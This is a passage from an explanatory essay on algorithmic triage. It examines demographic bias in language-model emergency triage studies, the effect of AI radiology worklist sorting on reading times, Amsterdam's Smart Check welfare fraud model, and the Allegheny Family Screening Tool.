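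They also counted the direction of the changes. For each pair with different levels, either the woman or the man got the less urgent one. Dividing the first count by the second gives a ratio that is 1 if the changes favour neither gender and higher if they put women at a disadvantage. These are the results for the five models:

| Model | Pairs with different levels | Pairs with different levels after removing name, age and gender | Women given the less urgent level, per man |
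|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

The second column gives reason to doubt that a patient's gender changes between a tenth and nearly half of triage decisions, which is what the first column suggests on its own.

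### How much of the change is chance?

Language models can give different answers to the same question, even on settings meant to prevent it. Young and Matthews allowed for this by treating any rate under 5% as chance, and all five models exceeded that in the main test. When the researchers removed name, age and gender, the two descriptions in each pair should have been identical, but DeepSeek still gave 11.9% of the pairs two different levels, almost as many as when the gender differed. Mistral and Nemotron gave two different levels more often when the descriptions were identical than when they differed.

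For those three models, the share of changed answers therefore provides almost no evidence about gender. Gemini's share does provide evidence, because its answers to identical descriptions were very consistent. About half of GPT-4.1-Nano's changes could be chance. This comparison isn't exact, because removing details might itself make a model less consistent. The researchers measured chance directly only for Gemini, by submitting 500 descriptions twice, and two answers changed.

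The direction of the changes is better evidence, because chance should move men and women down equally often. DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15 means the woman got the less urgent level in about 770 pairs and the man in about 360. The difference is 4.4% of all pairs, which is a more reasonable estimate of the bias than 12%. For Gemini, the same calculation gives 1.7%. With name, age and gender removed, DeepSeek's ratio fell to 1.00, which is what chance would produce.

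The bias was strongest for chest pain, where it could harm women most, so an average over all complaints understates it there. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 chest-pain pairs and the man in 10. Gemini gave the woman the less urgent level nearly five times as often as the man.

The random changes matter too, even though they don't single out women. Software isn't treating like cases alike if it gives nearly half of patients a different triage level when somebody swaps a name and gender, and does so even more often when nothing has changed. A hospital could reduce the randomness by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but that would leave DeepSeek's bias in place.

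### Why the obvious fixes are unreliable

Telling the models to ignore demographics brought Gemini's ratio down from 1.34 to 1.10, but DeepSeek's stayed at 2.12. Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano became much less consistent, changing their answers in 34% and 38% of pairs.

All five models agreed less with the nurses' triage levels when asked to reason step by step. Gemini put 93% of patients in level 1. Its gender ratio became 1.00, which is exact parity, but a hospital that followed its advice would treat patients almost in order of arrival. Because a model can pass a fairness test while barely separating patients by urgency, the test needs to report accuracy too.

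Removing name, age and gender reduced Gemini's accuracy only slightly, but it also makes the two descriptions in each pair identical, so a model can fail the test only by chance. A model might still guess a patient's gender or background from the medications or from how someone wrote up the complaint, and so treat real men and women differently. The test can't detect this because it keeps those clues the same in both descriptions.

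*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) varied 32 characteristics that can stand in for a patient's background, giving each a favourable and an unfavourable wording, and found that models discriminated through them. Deleting the obvious labels from a record therefore isn't enough to make it neutral.

Testing one attribute at a time can also miss problems that affect a combination of attributes. In *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek's ratio against women was 2.79 among Hispanic patients and 1.92 among Black patients. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied sex and race together. As Young and Matthews summarise the results, language models handled missing data and unfamiliar patients better than conventional machine learning did, but still showed demographic preferences in particular clinical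 situations.

### When the detail is medically relevant

A model can be right to change its answer when only the patient's age or gender changes. A good nurse would worry more about chest pain in a 70-year-old than in a 20-year-old, so a model that ignored age would be worse at triage. Gender can matter too, because some illnesses are much more common in one sex.

The hardest example comes from Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*. Wong described a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to three newer models, varying only the stated age and gender. To separate a real difference from chance, Wong asked each model 30 times per version. These are the shares of answers that sent young patients to the emergency room:

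| Model | Young women | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The models tended to diagnose the women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age. They referred these women to an ordinary doctor's appointment. For the men, they suggested raised pressure from an unknown cause, possibly a tumour, and called it an emergency. At age 65, the difference disappeared.

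The models correctly treated this condition as more common in young women, which could justify some difference in urgency. But a likely diagnosis doesn't rule out a tumour, and the condition itself can cause permanent loss of sight. The models also rated the symptoms as similarly severe in both sexes. The error resembles that of the two-step X-ray tool described earlier. Wong recommends judging urgency separately from how common each diagnosis is.

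This pattern is the opposite of the one in *EQUITRIAGE*, where Gemini's bias against women was absent under 45 and strongest over 65. Wong tested a single set of symptoms for which the patient's sex is informative, while Young and Matthews averaged over thousands of complaints. The studies also used different models. Neither study shows that AI triage is generally biased against younger or older women.

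A similar problem arises with children. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* tested whether a language model could pick the sicker of two children from their emergency department notes. When comparing an infant with an adolescent, the model was right nearly 90% of the time if the infant was sicker, but only half the time, no better than chance, if the adolescent was. Some caution about infants is sensible because they can deteriorate quickly, but it seems to have led this model to underestimate how sick the adolescents were.

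The same study compared the model with the levels clinicians had assigned. The clinicians' levels were right 91% of the time about which of two children would be admitted to hospital, and the model was right 85% of the time. The model did at least as well as the clinicians' levels at predicting longer intensive care stays and deaths within 30 days.

### Labels that carry stigma

Real outcomes also help show which changes do harm. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study published in October 2026 that used them. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas took records from two hospitals and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, though only one of each pair later deteriorated. They asked three open-source models which patient should go first. With neutral records, all three chose the right patient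 at rates well above chance.

The researchers then added one detail to the record of the patient who would get worse, and counted how often the model switched to the other patient. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that they made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

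Because the researchers knew who deteriorated, each switch put a patient who was about to get worse behind one who wasn't. This makes the result more informative than a changed ESI level. But adding a label to a patient's record artificially also breaks any real connection between the label and the patient's health. If frequent visitors are less likely to deteriorate, a model that uses this fact could be right more often overall while failing the frequent visitors who are seriously ill. The study shows which patients would be harmed if a model relied on the label, but it can't show whether relying on it improves accuracy.

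Stigmatising versions of a detail also caused more harmful switches than neutral versions in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This helps to rule out the possibility that adding any sentence would have had the same effect. However, the two versions didn't always state the same facts. One pair contrasted a patient on maintenance treatment for opioid addiction with a patient who had injected heroin that day. Some of the difference could come from the medical facts, although it is hard to see why recent heroin use should make a patient less urgent.

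A demographic label can also move patients up the queue. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues found that the models sent patients from marginalised groups to urgent care more often. If those patients are no sicker than others, this makes sicker people wait longer and may lead to unnecessary tests and treatment, even if it seems to correct for nurses' under-triage of Black patients.

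### From a different level to a longer wait

A changed ESI level doesn't necessarily change how long anyone waits. Moving a patient from level 4 to level 5 may make little difference, while moving one from level 2 to level 3 can be dangerous. Young and Matthews report a difference of 2.4 percentage points between the shares of women and men that DeepSeek put in level 1 or 2, presumably to the women's disadvantage.

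In the running example, an unflagged case waits 96 minutes longer than a flagged one. The earlier method for turning accuracy gaps into minutes implies that women would wait just over two minutes longer on average than men with the same records, or about five minutes longer at a load of 0.95. Almost all of this difference falls on about one woman in 40, who at the lower load would wait an hour and a half longer than a man with the same record. These numbers are only illustrative, because the test used equal numbers of patients from each ESI level where possible, unlike a real waiting room.

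In practice, a nurse would also see the patient. The descriptions in these tests leave out whether patients can walk, how hard they are breathing and how ill they look, all of which a nurse uses to choose a triage level. A nurse might catch the model's mistakes, or might have the same bias about frequent visitors that appears in the model's output and feel more confident because the two judgments match. Most of the models in these studies now have successors, and results differed so much between models that a hospital would have to test the one it plans to use.

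None of these studies gave nurses and language models the same fairness test, so we can't tell from them which is fairer. The closest comparison in Young and Matthews's review is a study of more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, which used a language model to look for bias in human triage. It found that patients got a less severe score about 2.1% more often when presented as female. That is close to the 1.7% for Gemini and about half the 4.4% for DeepSeek, but the hospitals, patients and methods were all different.

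Measuring how long patients actually wait would tell us more than another test using altered records. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* studied patients who turned out to have one of three dangerous conditions, including a major type of heart attack. It compared how quickly doctors ordered key tests and treatments for patients whom nurses had under-triaged and for the rest. A hospital that introduces an AI tool could make the same comparison for each group of patients, with and without the tool's advice.

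## Does AI sorting of medical scans get urgent patients read sooner?

AI triage gets urgent scans read sooner in some departments, by anything from a few minutes to more than five days. In others it makes no measurable difference, mostly for reasons that queueing theory would predict. Researchers can measure these waits directly, instead of estimating them from altered records, because hospital computers log when a scan finishes and when a radiologist reports on it.

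### What a triage device does to the reading list

Radiologists work through a *worklist*, a queue of unread scans. A triage device analyses each new scan of the type it covers, such as chest CTs ordered to look for blood clots in the lungs. If the result is positive, the device flags the scan or moves it to the top of the list. The same radiologist also reads other types of scan, which the device doesn't analyse, so those scans stay unflagged however urgent they are.

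*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) describes a queueing model that FDA researchers built to estimate how much time such a device saves. The model's inputs are the arrival rate, the reading times, the number of radiologists, how common the disease is, and the device's sensitivity and specificity. It also allows for emergency scans that a doctor wants read immediately, which go ahead of anything the AI flags. Like the Technion note, it assumes radiologists can interrupt a routine scan for a flagged one without losing any work.

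In one example, a single radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan and is busy 80% of the time, and 10% of patients have the disease. An AI device with 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity cuts those patients' average wait from 40 minutes to 4. If the radiologist is busy only 30% of the time, the average wait without AI is about 4 minutes, so even a perfect device could save very little.

The researchers also used earlier evidence on how delay affects stroke recovery to estimate that saving 40 minutes would leave about 11% of patients with less disability. That benefit requires treatment to start 40 minutes sooner, not just for the scan to be read sooner.

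### The disease that no device is looking for

Mastrianni and colleagues extended the model to several devices and diseases. Their stroke experiments include blocked large arteries in the brain and two kinds of bleeding around the brain, subdural and subarachnoid. One device checks for blocked arteries on CT scans taken with contrast dye, which make up 30% of the list. Another checks for subdural bleeds on plain CT scans, which make up the other 70%. No device checks for subarachnoid bleeds.

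The researchers gave both devices the average accuracy of similar FDA-cleared products, with sensitivities and specificities between 91% and 94%. One radiologist takes 30 minutes per scan and interrupts routine scans for flagged ones. At a load of 0.8, their inputs and the standard formulas give these average waits:

| Condition | No AI (minutes) | Artery device only (minutes) | Both devices, one shared front class (minutes) | Both devices, arteries ranked first (minutes) |
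|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | 120 | 11 | 18 | 13 |
| Subdural bleed | 120 | 127 | 16 | 18 |
| Subarachnoid bleed | 120 | 127 | 144 | 144 |

The artery device on its own is a good trade-off because it shortens the wait for its target patients by 109 minutes and lengthens the wait for patients with bleeds by 7. Adding the subdural device makes subarachnoid patients wait 24 minutes longer than they would with no AI. They then wait about two hours longer than subdural patients, even though Mastrianni and colleagues assumed for the experiment that subarachnoid bleeds were more urgent. A hospital that evaluated each device only on its target disease would judge both successful.

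Ranking flagged scans by disease, instead of grouping them all in one class, saves artery patients another five minutes but makes subdural patients wait about two minutes longer. It doesn't help subarachnoid patients, because it only reorders the scans already at the front of the queue. A less specific subdural device could help them, because it would mistakenly flag more of their scans.

Radiologists may prefer to finish the scan they are reading. With only the artery device in use, doing so raises the average wait for a blocked artery from 11 minutes to 33. The delay for everyone else falls only from 7 minutes to 6.

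These experiments probably overstate the danger to subarachnoid patients. The accuracy figures for the subdural device come from products that detect any bleeding inside the skull, which would presumably catch many subarachnoid bleeds too. The waits are also proportional to reading time, so the 24-minute delay would be 8 minutes if each scan took 10 minutes to read. But every department has some urgent conditions that none of its devices are designed to detect. Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data to test their predictions, because such a test would require knowing every disease in the queue and when each scan was opened.

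### A test at a Chicago hospital

The one-device model has had a real test. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) compared its predictions with 11,252 chest scans from a Chicago teaching hospital, taken before and after it adopted a device that flags lung clots. These are the average times from scan to first report for patients who had clots:

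| | Before AI (minutes) | After AI (minutes) | Saved (minutes) | Model's prediction (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 | 29.6 |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

The time saved was statistically significant during working hours but not at other times. The difference in load explains this well. A new scan arrived about every 2.2 minutes during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. With three radiologists taking about six minutes per scan, those rates imply loads of roughly 0.95 and 0.64.

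The match between model and hospital is less impressive than it looks, because the records didn't include how many radiologists were working, which staff estimated at three or four. The predictions in the table are for three, and with four the model predicts almost no time saved, even in working hours. Thompson and colleagues also had to discard about a third of the original scans because their timestamps had the report finished before the scan. As with any before-and-after comparison, something else may also have changed between the two periods.

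The study didn't measure the delay for patients without clots, but its figures imply that the device flagged only about 0.5% of the scans on the radiologists' list. By the earlier formula, the other scans would wait about 0.5% longer, which nobody would notice. In the stroke experiments, the two devices together flagged 23% of the list. A single narrow device on a long, mixed list therefore delays other patients very little, but the delay grows as a hospital adds more devices.

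Differences in load could also explain why earlier studies of lung-clot devices disagree. Of three that Thompson and colleagues cite, one found a significant saving of 12 minutes, while the others found savings of 7 and 8 minutes that could have been chance. The largest effect was for clots found by accident on scans ordered for another reason. In one study, the median time to report these fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148. But another study of accidental findings found no significant change, so a slow routine list doesn't guarantee a benefit.

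### Fast lanes and flags that staff ignore

Many hospitals sorted scans by urgency long before they had AI. A scan from the emergency department usually comes with a request to read it quickly, which leaves the software little to add. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, a 2021 study of a device that flags bleeding in the brain, shows this clearly. These are the median delays before a radiologist opened the scan:

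| Patient's location | Share of scans flagged | Unflagged scans (minutes) | Flagged scans (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 6% | 16 | 14 |
| Hospital ward | 41% | 298 | 298 |
| Outpatient clinic | 9% | 326 | 35 |

Radiologists were already opening emergency scans within about 15 minutes. Outpatient scans waited over five hours, so flagging made a big difference there. However, only 39 outpatient scans were flagged, and the study compared flagged scans with unflagged ones, not with the same kind of scan before the software was in use.

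Ward patients' scans waited about five hours, so there was plenty of room to shorten the wait, but the median was the same with or without a flag. The average was somewhat shorter for flagged scans, at 352 minutes against 390. The gap should have been much larger if radiologists had consistently read flagged scans first, so they seem to have ignored most of the flags. That may have been reasonable, because many ward patients probably had bleeds that their doctors already knew about and were monitoring with repeat scans, and flagging two scans in five doesn't help much with deciding which to read next.

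Radiologists could ignore these flags because they appeared in a separate window on the workstation. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes a second study that moved scans up the worklist without telling the radiologists. For non-urgent scans that the AI flagged, the median time to a report fell from 512 minutes to 19. Reordering the list avoids the problem of ignored alerts, but it stops radiologists from using what they know about a patient to overrule the order.

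### When the AI also drafts the report

A study of chest X-rays in Singapore found shorter turnaround times for every class of patient, which sorting alone can't achieve. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported 1,054 X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays in an order set by AI and with AI-drafted reports.

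With AI, the average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 711 minutes to 42 for critical X-rays, and from 826 to 88 for normal ones. Sorting alone would have made the normal X-rays take longer. They were reported sooner because the median time spent on each report fell from two minutes to about half a minute. The gap within the AI session, where critical X-rays were ready in about half the time of normal ones, is a better guide to the effect of sorting.

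Sridharan and colleagues warn that their measure starts when the radiologist sits down, so it isn't the time a patient waits. The two sessions also differed, since the first was part of routine work and the second used a saved set of X-rays. The study didn't test whether the faster reports were as accurate, which matters a great deal because the median time for a normal X-ray was 12 seconds.

### A faster report may not mean a faster diagnosis

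The largest randomised trial of worklist triage tested whether patients benefit from the time saved. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors at five English NHS trusts. The AI sent suspicious X-rays for immediate reading only on randomly chosen days. Radiologists could see its marks on the images every day, so the trial isolates the effect of reading order.

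The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a follow-up CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients did not start treatment any sooner.

Thirteen hours is only about 1% of the time these patients waited for a diagnosis. The AI moved them up the queue for a report. They then joined another queue for a CT scan, where the flag had no effect. The NHS recommends a CT on the same day as a suspicious X-ray, but only 88 patients in the prioritised group and 84 in the other got one.

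An earlier trial by some of the same researchers used no AI, but sped up both the reporting of X-rays and the next step. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022), specially trained radiographers reported X-rays immediately, and patients with suspicious results could go straight to CT. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, though the trial included only 49 cancers, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

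Stroke care suits AI better because a treatment team is often ready to act on an alert. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes one group of patients in which software for detecting blocked arteries was associated with the team being notified of the scan 22 minutes sooner. The procedure to reopen the artery began 23 minutes sooner, so none of the time saved seems to have been lost before treatment.

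Reading a scan sooner also doesn't help if the radiologist disagrees with the AI. Of the 558 lung cancers in the NHS trial, 53 were in patients whose X-ray the AI had marked as abnormal but the radiology report called normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 when both found something abnormal. In some of these patients, the AI may have marked something unrelated to the cancer. Expert reviewers found nothing that needed action in 81% of the disagreements they checked, and Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite errors by the people reporting the X-rays.

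### Using AI to decide how many people read a scan

AI can also change how much attention a scan gets. Breast screening programmes in many European countries have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI gave each mammogram a risk score. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so a patient whose score was wrongly low lost only the second opinion.

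Interim results showed that AI sorting reduced reading work by 44%. That implies an average of about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so about one woman in eight had two readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that at that stage radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.1 with standard reading.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) examined whether the single readers were missing cancers. They counted *interval cancers*, which screening didn't detect and which were found before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double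 reading for interval cancer* (2026). With 105,934 women split evenly between the groups, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93, or 12% fewer in the AI group.

A difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of showing that the AI-supported method was not worse by more than a set margin. The medical reference service epocrates reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

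The Swedish trial provides much stronger evidence about missed cases than the worklist studies do. When a study uses the radiologist's report to decide whether a scan was abnormal, a disease that both the AI and the radiologist miss counts as a correct negative. The Swedish trial followed all the women, including those with low scores, so many of the missed cancers eventually became apparent. Some interval cancers start growing only after screening, but randomisation should make these equally common in both groups.

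Two years of follow-up may be too short for a slow-growing cancer to cause symptoms, and finding more such cancers can raise sensitivity without helping the women who have them. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from those marks, or whether a single reader without them would have missed more cancers.

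## What happens when algorithms decide which reports and claims get investigated?

A false alarm in a queue for investigations harms the person flagged, unlike one in a queue for scans. Welfare investigators can demand an applicant's bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their home. This harm changes which differences between groups are unfair.

A model that the city of Amsterdam built to check welfare applications is a good illustration. These are the results for its first version, from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, except for the second row, which follows from the others:

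| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share flagged among those with a real problem (sensitivity) | 44% | 59% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

An ambulance service with these numbers would look biased against Dutch callers, because it would miss more of their emergencies. In a fraud check the third row matters more, and there non-Dutch applicants fare much worse. In the last row Dutch applicants fare worse again, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. Someone could use this table to accuse the model of bias against either group.

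### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. More than half of those investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, MIT Technology Review, via Pulitzer Center, 2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first review. The city wanted fewer investigations, and it wanted more of them to find a real problem.

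The city also argued that early checks help applicants, because people have to repay any money they weren't entitled to. It projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The whole government resigned over the scandal in 2021. So Amsterdam chose a model whose workings staff could inspect. The city gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but left out nationality, gender and age. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

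The city chose to equalise the fourth measure in the table, the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, in order to spread needless investigations evenly. But when one group has more real problems than the other, a smaller share of its members are innocent, so the same rate of wrongful flags makes each innocent member more likely to be flagged. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure to 13.7%, it would have met its own definition of fairness, but the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

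In 2022 the city tried the model on recent applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Withholding nationality from the model hadn't prevented this, presumably because other facts about an applicant correlate with it.

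The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists *reweighted* its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. They gave more weight to Western nationals with real problems in their applications and non-Western nationals with nothing wrong, and less weight to the other two groups. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western nationals, and in internal tests it was 20% better than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating.

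The city ran a live pilot in 2023 on nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the people it flagged were barely more likely to have a real problem. The model was also biased again, in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot.

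### Why testing before launch wasn't enough

The extra investigations are the easier failure to explain. More than half of the past cases in the training data had a real problem, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the ordinary population. A model trained on those cases will predict problems too often in the ordinary population. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

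Even a well-calibrated tool would raise many false alarms when real problems are rare. The Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients, put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. At that rate, a tool with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, like the one in the running example, would flag 24 fraudulent applications in every 1,000 along with 97 that were not fraudulent, so about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

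The reversed bias is more puzzling, and some of it could be chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women against 80 men, and a gap that large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated both alike. The encouraging result after reweighting may also have been partly luck. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, and given these numbers I think that was reasonable.

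The city's tests also covered only the groups it had thought to check. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, and that correcting the nationality bias had made this worse. It also found that reweighting widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. When groups really do differ, an imperfect model can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. But a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. In the pilot, Smart Check wasn't more accurate than caseworkers, so it had little advantage in accuracy to give up for fairness.

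Testing on past applications caught the first bias before it harmed anyone, but it couldn't show that the corrected model would behave the same way on the next year's applicants. The City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, still lists equal treatment and better accuracy among the model's advantages, although it now gives the model's status as "out of use".

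Critics had opposed the project before the live pilot began. In March 2022, the Participation Council called on the city to drop it, saying that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the data by nationality wouldn't guarantee fair treatment of groups such as migrant women. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. That would be a much safer use of the same technology, since someone flagged by mistake would receive little more than an unnecessary letter.

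Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it also meant going back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Stopping still seems right to me. The model was supposed to replace the caseworkers because it would be better, and after spending about €500,000 the city couldn't show that it was.

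### How Allegheny County screens reports of neglect

In child protection, a missed case or a false alarm can harm a family. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 hotline calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and can't investigate them all.

Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the first automated risk model in American child protection, since August 2016. A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 states had considered predictive tools for child welfare and 11 were using them.

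Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe how the process works:

1. Someone reports a concern. If the allegation meets the state's legal definition of abuse, the county must investigate. The other reports, about 85% of the total, mostly allege neglect, and the county can close them without a visit.
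2. For these other reports, a call screener reviews the allegation and looks up the household in the county's linked records, which cover earlier child protection cases, courts, jail and other public services.
3. The screener runs the tool. It gives each child in the home a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest.
4. If that score is above 17 and there is a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the tool recommends closing the report.
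5. The screener recommends what to do and a supervisor decides. Closing a high-risk report requires the supervisor's explicit approval. If there is an investigation, the investigator doesn't see the score.

A closed report is a diverted case. Some families get other help, but in many cases nobody visits and the wait never ends.

### What the score predicts

On its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services loosely describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The model actually predicts whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates.

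Removal is a decision by the child protection system, so it is an imperfect measure of harm. The model counts a child whose abuse nobody discovers as safe, and a child whom a court removed needlessly as endangered. If the system has been quicker to remove children from some kinds of family, the model will give those families higher risk scores.

Other measures of harm aren't obviously better than removal. Chouldechova and colleagues described the tool's development and fairness checks in 2018, working with data on about 80,000 calls. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), one measure of future harm in those data is whether somebody reported the child again. New reports depend on who is watching the family, and a neighbour or teacher can report a child who is safe. A removal at least requires a judge to agree that something is seriously wrong.

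*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, examines other design choices that affect families and treats technical decisions about the tool as policy decisions. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, the ACLU's analysis found that the tool led to higher rates of investigation for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. This may be partly because people who rely on public services leave more traces in public records than, for example, a family that pays privately for addiction treatment.

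Showing only the highest score in the household is one of these choices. If each child had an independent 10% chance of a high score, a family with one child would have a 10% chance of a high-risk notice, and a family with three would have a 27% chance. Siblings' scores tend to be similar, so the real effect is smaller. But reports involving Black children in Allegheny list more children on average, so the rule could widen the racial gap without using race.

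Families also have trouble contesting a score. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, told Ho and Burke (2022) of the Associated Press that she worries about fighting something she can't see.

Defenders of the tool point first to how screeners worked before it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) says the records contain hundreds of data elements, which workers find hard to use systematically in each case. The county expected screeners to review the records but had no way to check whether they did, and it never told them how their decisions turned out. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that some would call it unethical not to use a model if it would improve these decisions. An ethical review that the county commissioned found the tool appropriate largely because it was more accurate than the earlier approach.

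### Did the tool widen the racial gap?

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those the county had to investigate. Before the tool, the county investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving only white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with similar scores and circumstances, the gap fell by about half, from 6.4 points to 3.3.

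The gap shrank most among the highest-scoring cases, where the default is to investigate. It fell by 65% there, and the improvement lasted. The overall gap narrowed sharply in the year the tool arrived but then widened again.

This is consistent with the ACLU's finding. A tool can recommend investigating Black families more often than white ones and still narrow the gap, if the gap was wider when screeners worked without it. Workers may have narrowed it further by overriding the tool.

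A racial gap in investigation rates can also close in a bad way, if the county investigates more white families rather than fewer Black families. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group critical of child protection agencies, argued that the county should treat Black families more like white families, "not the other way around". In the raw figures, the gap narrowed mostly in the way NCCPR wanted, as the share of reports that the county investigated fell by 4.0 points for Black children and 0.7 points for white children.

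But some of that drop had nothing to do with the tool. Investigation rates were already falling before 2016. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) describes an independent evaluation by Stanford researchers, which found that the tool halted the decline. The tool increased investigations among the highest-scoring families.

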